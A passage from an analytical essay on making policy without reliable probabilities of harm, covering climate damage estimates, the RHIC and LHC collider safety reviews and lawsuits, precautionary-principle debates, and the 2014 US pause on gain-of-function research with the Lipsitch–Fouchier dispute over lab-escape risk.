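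The IPCC adopted a calibrated scale in its third assessment report in 2001, nine years after governments adopted the convention. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider had already written guidance on uncertainty for its scientists. In the volume on physical science, "likely" meant a 66% to 90% chance and "very likely" meant 90% to 99%. One of the volume's chapters, *Detection of Climate Change and Attribution of Causes*, concluded that greenhouse gases were likely to have caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. Readers could tell roughly what "likely" meant there, which they could not do with the verbal forecasts that Hickman criticises.

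### The price of a warmer world

Estimating the damage from a given amount of warming was much harder than estimating the warming. Economists had to predict how people not yet born would farm, build and move in a climate that no modern society had experienced. They also had to decide what a lost species or a human life was worth.

The economist William Nordhaus supplied one of the first widely used estimates. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, trace how he reached it. He began with a loss of 0.25% of American income for 3°C of warming, and raised this to 1% to allow for harms he could not measure. He then raised it to 1.33% for the whole world, since many poorer countries depend more on farming. Finally, he assumed that damage grows with the square of the warming:

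loss of world output = 1.33% × (warming ÷ 3°C)²

Under the formula, doubling the warming therefore quadruples the damage. The formula and both adjustments were matters of judgement, and no country had warmed enough to test them.

Roughgarden and Schneider built similar formulas from estimates by William Cline, Samuel Fankhauser, James Titus and Richard Tol. The table shows what each formula gives.

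| Basis of the estimate | Loss of world output at 3°C | Loss at 6°C |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Titus | 1.9% | 7.5% |
| Cline | 2.1% | 8.4% |
| Fankhauser | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| Tol | 2.9% | 11.5% |

These figures agree more closely than they should, because Roughgarden and Schneider applied Nordhaus's squared relationship and his adjustment for poorer countries to all of them. The differences still changed the recommended carbon tax. In Nordhaus's economic model, the tax was less than $10 a ton over the following two decades with his own formula, and it doubled with Fankhauser's or Tol's.

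For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), Nordhaus also surveyed 19 other experts, including natural scientists, environmental economists, and other social scientists, most of them mainstream economists. He asked about three cases: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. He also asked how likely each was to cause a "high-consequence outcome", a lasting loss of at least a quarter of the world's output.

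Eighteen of them estimated the economic damage. For 3°C of warming, two expected a loss of less than 0.3% of world output and two expected more than 15%. For the fastest warming, the answers ranged from 0.8% to 62%. On average, natural scientists were far more pessimistic than mainstream economists, with environmental economists in between. People who expected heavy damage also tended to attribute more of it to things that national accounts leave out, such as the loss of species.

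Nineteen people are too few to show what either profession believed, but the split between economists and natural scientists is still informative. Each group could claim to know more about part of the problem, economists about how societies adapt and natural scientists about the changes they would have to adapt to. No record of similar events existed to show which group was right. AI experts and superforecasters were similarly divided in the 2022 tournament, but they also disagreed about whether the dangerous technology would ever exist.

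Some of the harm was easier to predict, because it followed from physics. In 1990 the IPCC forecast that the sea would rise about 65 centimetres by the end of the 21st century. James Titus and Vijay Narayanan later combined existing models with the opinions of 20 specialists. They estimated a 50% chance that climate change would raise the sea by more than 34 centimetres by 2100, and a 1% chance of more than a metre. An engineer can use figures like these to plan a sea wall without knowing the total cost of climate change to the world.

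Whether climate policy counts against claim B therefore depends on what the required probability must cover. If a sound estimate of warming and its direct physical effects is enough, even binding limits on emissions would have met the requirement by the 1990s. If governments also need a justified estimate of the damage to human life and income, which they did not have then, claim B would have ruled out most compulsory cuts.

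The 1997 Kyoto Protocol would be a fairer test than the convention. It required developed countries to cut their combined emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. But many people thought its limits were a mistake, and the United States never ratified it, so a defender of claim B could reject the protocol without taking an unusual position.

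## Particle colliders and other fears that governments did not act on

If governments may restrict people without a justified probability of harm, they need another way to decide which frightening possibilities to ignore. Some people feared that two of the world's most powerful particle colliders, which smash beams of atomic nuclei or smaller particles together at close to the speed of light, would destroy the Earth. A rule that any story of catastrophe justifies a ban would have stopped both colliders. Governments let them run, and few people now think that was a mistake.

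### Strangelets at Brookhaven

Brookhaven National Laboratory built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to collide gold nuclei. In July 1999, as staff prepared to start it, *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner asking about black holes, and the *Sunday Times* ran an article headlined "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". John Marburger, the laboratory's director, asked four physicists to assess the danger.

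*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* quickly dismissed black holes, because gravity in the collisions would have only about 10⁻²² of the strength of the nuclear force. It also considered whether a collision could tip empty space into a more stable state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had already caused about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions close enough for the effects to have reached the Earth by now, without causing such a change. RHIC would cause about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

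The physicists paid most attention to strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain particles called strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again, and attract another nucleus. In theory this could continue until the whole planet had become strange matter.

For that to happen, four things would have to be true: strange matter is stable, very small lumps of it last long enough to do damage, those lumps are negatively charged, and the collider can make them. Jaffe and colleagues had reasons to doubt each condition. For instance, strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Using a model that they thought greatly overstated the danger, they calculated that a typical dangerous strangelet would appear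 once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes much the same list of conditions from the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who called the production of strangelets at RHIC "exceedingly unlikely".

The Moon's survival was also evidence against the danger. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times, and a dangerous strangelet that came to rest there would have converted the Moon long ago. These collisions are not an exact match for those in a collider, where two beams meet head-on and a strangelet could emerge slowly and settle in nearby matter. A strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it stopped. The collisions also differ because gold nuclei are heavier than iron nuclei.

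Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to avoid the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Some of the resulting strangelets would drift slowly until a forming star swept them up. They would then convert the star into strange matter in an explosion resembling a supernova, but astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. This argument also had a gap, because a strangelet might last the roughly ten-millionth of a second needed to be dangerous in a laboratory but decay long before it reached a star.

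The table gives the upper limits on the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years of operation. The last column shows each limit multiplied by the world population at the time, about six billion.

| Evidence | Main assumption | Upper limit on the risk | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon | Iron hitting iron at lower energies is a fair test | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
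| Survival of the Moon | Only nuclei as heavy as gold count, but lower energies are a fair test | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon | Iron is a fair test, but only at RHIC's energies | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Survival of the Moon | Only nuclei as heavy as gold count, and only at RHIC's energies | None | No limit |
| Rate of supernovae | Strangelets would destroy the Earth quickly | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
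| Rate of supernovae | Strangelets would take up to a billion years | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

Jaffe and colleagues admitted that no purely empirical limit was completely satisfactory under the worst assumptions about how strangelets behave. They considered some of those assumptions bizarre and relied mainly on theory.

### Kent's objection to the limits

An early version of the physicists' review said that limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) replied that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 limit on the chance of destroying the Earth. The reviewers had withdrawn the remark after he complained, and had tightened their limits about tenfold. But Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the strength of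 the early version, which was still on Brookhaven's website in 2003.

Dar and colleagues had made a similar mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year runs. If the risk per run were at their limit of 2 in 100 million, the chance that one of those runs would destroy the Earth would be about 63%.

Kent thought people should judge such limits by expected deaths. He doubted that the government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so he thought a limit allowing 120 expected deaths could not be enough by itself. Multiplying the limit by the world's population is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. De Rujula called it "absurd", but his remark did not explain why this harm should be an exception.

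Kent was right that the limits alone did not show the experiment to be safe. But as he stressed, an upper limit is not an estimate of the risk. A limit of 2 in 100 million is compatible with a true risk of zero, and he did not dispute the theoretical case that the risk was close to zero.

Kent also suggested a much stricter standard. British policy on nuclear waste required the risk of an accident that might kill about five people to be below 1 in a million a year. If an accident that kills everyone is a billion times worse, its probability should be below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowers the limit to 10⁻²². He conceded that the benefits of research might justify a looser standard. The standard would also be hard to apply in practice, because physicists would have to be almost inconceivably sure of their own reasoning to promise a risk of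 10⁻¹⁵.

### Black holes at CERN

The fear of black holes returned as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, prepared to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. Frank Wilczek, one of the Brookhaven reviewers, had given theoretical reasons why no existing type of accelerator could make a black hole. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might then make microscopic black holes.

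Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, again began with cosmic rays. They calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision had hit the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. For the stars in the visible universe, the equivalent was about 10³¹ programmes.

As at Brookhaven, the comparison was imperfect because a black hole from a cosmic ray would be moving fast and could pass straight through the Earth, while one from the LHC might stay. The physicists answered this in several steps:

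1. Black holes this small should evaporate almost at once by Hawking radiation. Physicists broadly accept that this radiation exists, though nobody has observed it directly.
2. If they did not evaporate, most would have an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of charged black holes made by cosmic rays, with no visible effect.
3. If they were somehow both stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars would still be dense enough to stop them. In the theories where a black hole could consume the Earth quickly, it would consume these stars quickly too, yet old ones still exist.

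Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, so critics had some reason to want a more independent assessment. However, a committee of 20 outside scientists endorsed the result. The reasoning was strong because anyone who still feared the collider had to reject several well-supported ideas.

### When the safety argument might be wrong

The reviewers published no probability of a black-hole disaster, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a tiny number means little, because the chance that the number is wrong must be much larger.

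Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe X given that the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. This is a thousand times the risk in the report, so the total risk is also about one in a million.

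Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers for serious flaws if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also count about 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The formula also applies to the wartime calculation that an atomic bomb could not ignite the air.

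In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the case for RHIC's safety. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if collisions often destroyed planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived by chance.

But Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected upper limit on the risk was lower, at 10⁻¹² a year compared with 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the supernova argument. A faulty safety argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, may be extremely small. Ord and colleagues calculated that if people would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, then P(X|not A) had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument. Someone who thinks the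 feared process is physically absurd could reasonably set the probability far lower.

Nobody can measure P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, because nobody has a record of flawed doomsday calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no model can estimate the risk that remains if the model itself is wrong. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰, but the number that replaces it is still partly a guess.

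Relying on several independent arguments is less dangerous than relying on one, which is why the successive steps in the CERN review were valuable. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent recommended assigning some experts to attack the safety case. Ord and colleagues also suggested this.

### The lawsuits

Wagner sued to stop RHIC from running at full energy, but courts in New York and San Francisco dismissed his cases. In 2008 he and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy in Hawaii over the LHC. They wanted the government to produce an environmental impact statement because it had helped pay for the machine (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*). Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but dismissed the case because American involvement was too slight to give her jurisdiction. An appeals court upheld the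 dismissal in 2010 and described the plaintiffs' fear as speculative.

CERN was also hard to sue in Switzerland and France, because treaties with both countries protect it from their courts. Opponents also turned to the European Court of Human Rights and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In 2010 the German court held that complainants had to explain how the experiment might cause the harm they feared, even if that harm was the destruction of the Earth, and that general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough.

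Courts have sometimes stopped dangerous work without a firm estimate of the risk. Johnson describes a 1946 case in which a railway in Kentucky tried to stop a coal company from removing the coal pillars that held up a mine. The trial judge thought a fatal landslide too unlikely and ruled for the company. The appeals court reversed his decision, saying it would not "gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Applied literally, that standard would have stopped the LHC too. But everyone in the Kentucky case understood how removing the pillars could bring down the mountainside, and the trial judge had found some slipping probable.

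### Self-replicating nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines capable of copying themselves might spread out of control and consume all living things. Journalists called this "grey goo". In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices a few millionths of a millimetre across.

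Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), gave no probability of grey goo. It found no evidence in peer-reviewed research that such machines were possible, and no serious interest in making them, so it concluded that regulators did not need to act. That year, Drexler himself argued in a paper with Chris Phoenix that useful nanotechnology did not require self-replicating machines.

The same report was stricter about nanoparticles, which companies were already making. A substance can be more toxic as very fine particles, and doctors knew that asbestos fibres and air pollution damaged the lungs. The working group recommended that nobody release free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. It had no reliable probability of harm for these particles either, but it proposed the restriction because they existed and could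 do damage in a known way.

### Rules for choosing between fears

Maximin, the rule Tokson recommends, would have prohibited both colliders, because the worst possible result of running them, the end of the world, was worse than remaining ignorant about particle physics. The rule leads to the same prohibition however absurd the feared catastrophe is.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to limit the rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Building on conditions that John Rawls had set out, he defended maximin only when:

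- decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have
- they care little about gaining more than maximin guarantees them
- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept
- the threats they are considering are realistic

The destruction of the Earth plainly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. Many people would also give up new physics to avoid it, though physicists might disagree. But the strangelet and black-hole scenarios were not realistic, because they required several unlikely things to be true at once. Gardiner's version therefore does not require a ban. This result depends almost entirely on the condition that outcomes be realistic, and Gardiner offers no precise test for that.

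In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation creates risks too. He defends special precautions against catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, but wants governments to consider what those precautions cost and what new dangers they bring. CERN was spending more than $900 million a year in 2008, and cancelling the LHC would have wasted years of work, while a safety review cost very little by comparison. Sunstein's approach therefore supports the review much more strongly than a ban. It is less helpful when a ban would be cheap, because the low cost of a precaution does not make a fear plausible.

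Neil Manson raised a more basic problem in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). He compared the principle to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. The usual reply is that there could be many gods, including one who punishes people for believing in the wrong one. Similarly, if a merely possible catastrophe is enough reason to forbid an activity, someone can also imagine a catastrophe that results from forbidding it. For example, the LHC might lead to a discovery that later saves humanity. Kent accepted that research might have such benefits, and that their probability need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵.

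Ord and colleagues faced the same problem when people asked whether their formula would forbid dropping a pencil. They answered that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it and holding on to it seem equally likely to do so, and the two dangers cancel out. That answer works for pencils, but the possible dangers and benefits of colliders are more specific, so somebody has to judge which are more plausible.

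In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel answers Manson with a requirement of proportionality, which combines consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the standard of evidence used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. Efficiency means choosing the less burdensome of the precautions that pass this test. If a bare possibility of disaster is enough to ban the LHC, it is also enough to forbid the ban, because the ban might prevent a vital discovery. Requiring a scientifically plausible mechanism avoids this contradiction, but the fear of black holes doesn't meet that standard. When a fear does meet it, efficiency favours less burdensome steps, such as Kent's proposal to do more theoretical work and some cautious trial experiments before running RHIC fully.

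Steel's requirement is the most useful of these rules because it explains what is wrong with acting on every imaginable disaster. But scientists still have to decide what counts as plausible, and they can be wrong, as Wilczek's argument about black holes shows.

### The alien ship and the alien landing

Dismissing far-fetched fears is different from treating uncertainty as a sign of safety. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen, who had called AI catastrophe a distant possibility like any other imagined future. Alexander calls the argument that nobody can predict what will happen, so everything will be fine, the "safe uncertainty fallacy". He asks readers to suppose that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Not knowing what the aliens wanted would hardly be a reason to relax.

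He also rejects the idea that a disaster must be unlikely because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. People can always divide the harmless outcomes more finely, and the outcomes need not be equally likely. This objection counts against his own suggestion that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% probability. Whether a collider destroys the Earth and whether it destroys only the Moon are both yes-or-no questions, and someone who knew nothing could not give 50% to every such possibility.

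Narayanan and Kapoor use aliens to make the opposite point. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence and ignore the number if they had none. *Big bang, low bar* defends low standards of evidence against the worry that they would prohibit almost everything, on the grounds that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. The alien example weakens this defence because even a large claimed probability can be worthless if there is no evidence for it.

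The two examples are compatible. In Alexander's story, astronomers have seen a ship, while Narayanan and Kapoor's example involves only a forecast. The collider fears were closer to the forecast, since nobody had seen a strangelet or a microscopic black hole. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers but do not infer that AI must be safe, so they do not commit the fallacy. They would commit it if they treated the lack of a reliable estimate as evidence that the risk was low.

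### Why the colliders went ahead

Governments acted on CFCs when chemists had measured the main reactions, and on privately held plutonium when people knew what a nuclear bomb could do. The feared collider disasters were possible only if accepted physics was wrong in several places. The fears also conflicted with observation, since the Moon and old stars had survived similar particle collisions. Grey goo would have required a machine that nobody knew how to build.

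The Apollo quarantine fits this pattern less well, because lunar germs were as hypothetical as strangelets. But many known microbes cause disease, so only the existence of lunar germs was in doubt. Meteorites from the Moon may already have exposed Earth to any germs there, but scientists did not identify a lunar meteorite until the 1980s. The precaution was also much less restrictive, because NASA could isolate three astronauts for three weeks and still explore the Moon, whereas the only complete protection against a dangerous collider was never to switch it on.

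Governments did not act partly for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The laboratories chose their own reviewers, and no court examined the science in a full trial. CERN would have had the same legal immunity even if the danger had been more plausible. Government inaction is therefore weak evidence that the colliders were safe, much weaker than the physics.

A government can reject claim B, that restrictive policy needs a justified probability, without having to act on every frightening story. It can still require a plausible mechanism and a proportionate response. A defender of claim B could reply that calling a threat "realistic" is already a rough judgement that its probability is not negligible. That seems right, but officials can justify this judgement with evidence for each step of the mechanism, as they did with CFCs, even when they cannot justify choosing between probabilities of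 1% and 0.01%.

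## The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research funding

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for a small group of experiments that might make dangerous viruses deadlier or easier to catch. Unlike strangelets, which nobody had ever seen, laboratory infections and flu pandemics had happened before, so part of the risk could be estimated from records of past cases. Even so, estimates that started from the same records differed by a factor of about 40 million.

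### Bird flu in ferrets

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a germ in ways that increase its ability to cause disease, spread or infect new kinds of host. They hope to predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare for outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The term can also cover harmless laboratory work, so critics often speak of "potential pandemic pathogens", meaning new germs that are likely to be dangerous and spread easily between people.

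The controversy began in 2011 with H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin separately made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which genetic changes health officials should look for in wild viruses.

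When the two teams submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*, the editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, to review them. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at that stage because someone might misuse them. The board first wanted the details left out, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile 39 flu researchers had agreed to stop such work for 60 days, a voluntary pause like the one biologists observed before Asilomar. They extended it, and *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that they ended it only after a year.

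Three lapses at government laboratories in 2014 revived the argument. Staff at the CDC may have been exposed to live anthrax bacteria that colleagues believed were dead. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. The CDC also disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a milder flu sample with H5N1 and sent it elsewhere. These lapses made it harder to believe that good laboratories avoid serious mistakes, though none was a gain-of-function experiment and nobody is known to have fallen ill. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that NIH later commissioned, lists all three in explaining why the government acted.

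### What the pause covered

The pause applied to projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Scientists could still study natural strains unless their tests were likely to have those effects. Disease surveillance and vaccine development continued, and the head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

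According to *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014), NIH identified 18 of its projects that might fall under the pause and later let several continue. The government also asked scientists with existing grants or private funding to stop such research voluntarily.

Officials gave no probability of a pandemic when they announced the pause. They planned to have the risks assessed during the pause.

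### An estimate from laboratory accidents

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a centre for health security, supported the pause and offered an example of the calculation they wanted the government to carry out in detail. They multiplied three quantities:

1. **The chance of an infection.** American laboratories working with dangerous germs at biosafety level 3, the second-strictest of four levels, had reported four infections. The laboratories had been observed for a combined 2,044 years, so the rate was about 0.2% per laboratory per year.
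2. **The chance that it spreads.** A simulation of a worker infected with a transmissible flu had suggested that the virus would escape control 10% to 20% of the time. Simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%, and Lipsitch and Inglesby used this wider range.
3. **The number of deaths.** Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. The new virus might kill 1% of those infected if it was greatly weakened, or 60% if it was as deadly as H5N1 appeared to be.

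The first two quantities give a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work. With the third, the expected toll is between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby also tried records from the government's own infectious disease laboratories, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. That rate leads to higher tolls.

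Lipsitch and Inglesby's published figures contain a slip. They put the lowest death toll from a pandemic at 2 million, but if 24% of seven billion people were infected and 1% of those died, the toll would be about 17 million. Their expected toll of 2,000 fits the larger number, since 0.01% of 2 million is only 200.

Only the infection rate came directly from records of laboratory accidents, and it was approximate. The four infections were all at level 3, but the 2,044 years included laboratories at other levels, so the true rate at level 3 was probably higher. The chance of spread came from models, and Lipsitch and Inglesby called the death rate of a new strain unpredictable. They also said the result might be too high, partly because most laboratories doing this work took stricter precautions and because a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people.

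The record of laboratory infections provides little evidence about the second step. The simulation study *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) notes that American laboratories at all levels reported 11 infections between 2004 and 2010, and that none passed to anyone else. But none of the 11 involved a virus, let alone a flu adapted to spread through the air. Eleven infections is also a small sample. Even if each had a 24% chance of spreading, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none did (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

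### Fouchier's answer

Lipsitch presented his figures at a National Academies symposium in December 2014. Fouchier responded, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". He published his own numbers the following month.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier started with the same four infections and lowered the estimated risk for each precaution at his laboratory in Rotterdam. He calculated that one of the ten people with access to the laboratory would become infected less than once in a million years. An infection would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years, which he called negligible because the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

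The table breaks down the gap between his result and Lipsitch and Inglesby's, with both expressed as a risk per laboratory per year.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Risk divided by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four infections was viral, so he counted fewer than one | 4 | Accident reports |
| His laboratory had 10 people, compared with an average of about 34 | 3.4 | Staff numbers |
| Airtight cabinets, experienced staff and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
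| Staff were vaccinated against H5N1 | 2.9 | Studies of ordinary flu vaccines |
| Staff would take an antiviral drug after any exposure | 5 | Studies of the drug |
| A vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some supporting studies |
| Quarantine would cut the worker's contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 | Judgement about how well quarantine works |
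| The virus would spread less well than a pandemic flu | 2 | Judgement based on ferret experiments |

Multiplying all eight gives the factor of about 40 million. The four adjustments based on records or on studies of vaccines and drugs reduce the risk by a factor of about 200, and the other four reduce it by a further factor of 200,000. Without these last four, Fouchier's method would have put the annual chance of a pandemic between 1 in 2 million and 6 in a million, which is low but far higher than once in 33 billion years.

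Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had an exact figure for the effectiveness of each safety measure, and he introduced the factor of 10 with "I assume". He was right that an average for all laboratories is a poor guide to one with unusually good equipment, and some discount for his precautions was reasonable. But he called his figures conservative, which is hard to accept for two separate factors of 100 that nobody had measured.

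Fouchier also considered Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls unrealistic. Mild cases of H5N1 often go unreported, so the true death rate could be far below 60%. He did not offer an alternative figure.

### What the critics replied

Lipsitch and Inglesby examined each of these adjustments in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015). Fouchier had treated an absence of viral infections as evidence that the rate was below 1 in 2,044. They pointed out that zero infections in that many years is compatible with any rate up to about 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is hardly lower than their original 0.2%. They also thought he had counted some protection twice, because many workers in the accident record had already received vaccines or prompt treatment, and the 0.2% partly reflected those benefits.

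By their own estimate, vaccination and treatment would make an infected worker about 5 to 8 times less infectious, and only if someone noticed the infection in time. They objected to the factors of 10 and 100 for cabinets and quarantine because no data supported them. They also noted that in recent CDC accidents, workers had taken dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was safe. A laboratory's airtight cabinets cannot protect people who unknowingly handle such material in another building.

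Quarantine and the antiviral drug can help only if somebody realises that a worker has been exposed. Suppose that one infection in ten goes unnoticed. Even if quarantine makes the other nine a hundred times less likely to spread, the overall risk falls only by a factor of about nine (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.11). Fouchier multiplied the effects of his precautions as though each would work regardless of whether the others had failed. The National Academies had rejected the contamination formula for icy moons in 2012 partly because it made the same mistake.

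Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited Ord and colleagues' warning that a tiny calculated risk matters less than the chance that the calculation is wrong. If there were one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's discounts were worthless and the critics' lowest estimate was correct, the risk would be about 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his highest figure.

The dispute was also about whether the research was useful. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that the experiments would then also be a poor guide to which wild viruses threaten people. If a quarter of ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to humans, they reasoned, the risk from the research would fall by three-quarters but remain very high, and health officials using the results would focus on the wrong virus at least three times out of four.

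This argument is weaker than their criticism of the numbers. Very few bird flu viruses cause a pandemic, so a warning sign that was right even one time in four would be extremely valuable. Their better point was that nobody had shown the warning signs to be that reliable. No one had ever identified a pandemic flu before it began to spread, and the 2009 pandemic virus lacked one of the mutations experts considered a danger sign.

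In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (2015), Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument. He supposed that 30 laboratories, all as safe as the one in Rotterdam, did this work for ten years. The chance of at least one infection escaping into the community would be 0.03%. If one such infection in ten started a pandemic and the pandemic killed 140 million people, the expected toll would be 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. Klotz wrote that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year.

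Klotz's calculation is correct, but it uses only half of Fouchier's argument. Fouchier thought that at most 3 infections in 100,000 would spread, whereas Klotz assumed one in ten. With Fouchier's figure, all 30 laboratories together would be expected to cause between one and two deaths over the ten years. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, complained that Klotz gave no scientific reason for any particular adjustment to the numbers. The complaint was fair, but Fouchier had also given no scientific reason for several of his own adjustments.

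### Gryphon Scientific's assessment

NIH commissioned an independent assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. The eight-month study produced a report of about a thousand pages. Casagrande (2016), who led the study, explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that its purpose was to measure how much riskier the modified viruses were than the natural strains laboratories already handled.

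Gryphon could make that comparison for accidents, estimating, for example, how much the danger of an escape would increase if a virus became more transmissible. But it could not reliably estimate the absolute risk, because too much basic information about laboratory safety was missing. Its analysis of theft and deliberate misuse was only partly quantitative.

Comparing a modified virus with a natural one is not enough to judge whether an experiment is acceptable. Making a virus ten times as dangerous is alarming if the original chance of a pandemic is one in 10,000, but unimportant if it is one in 10 billion. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier disagreed mostly about that original chance.

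Klotz (2015), *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, used Gryphon's numbers to calculate an absolute risk anyway, and put the chance of a pandemic at 1.8 in 100,000 if ten laboratories did the work for ten years. That is roughly 1 in 5 million per laboratory per year, which is hundreds of times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate and thousands of times higher than Fouchier's highest. This was one critic's reading of the report, so it does not show that Gryphon had settled the question.

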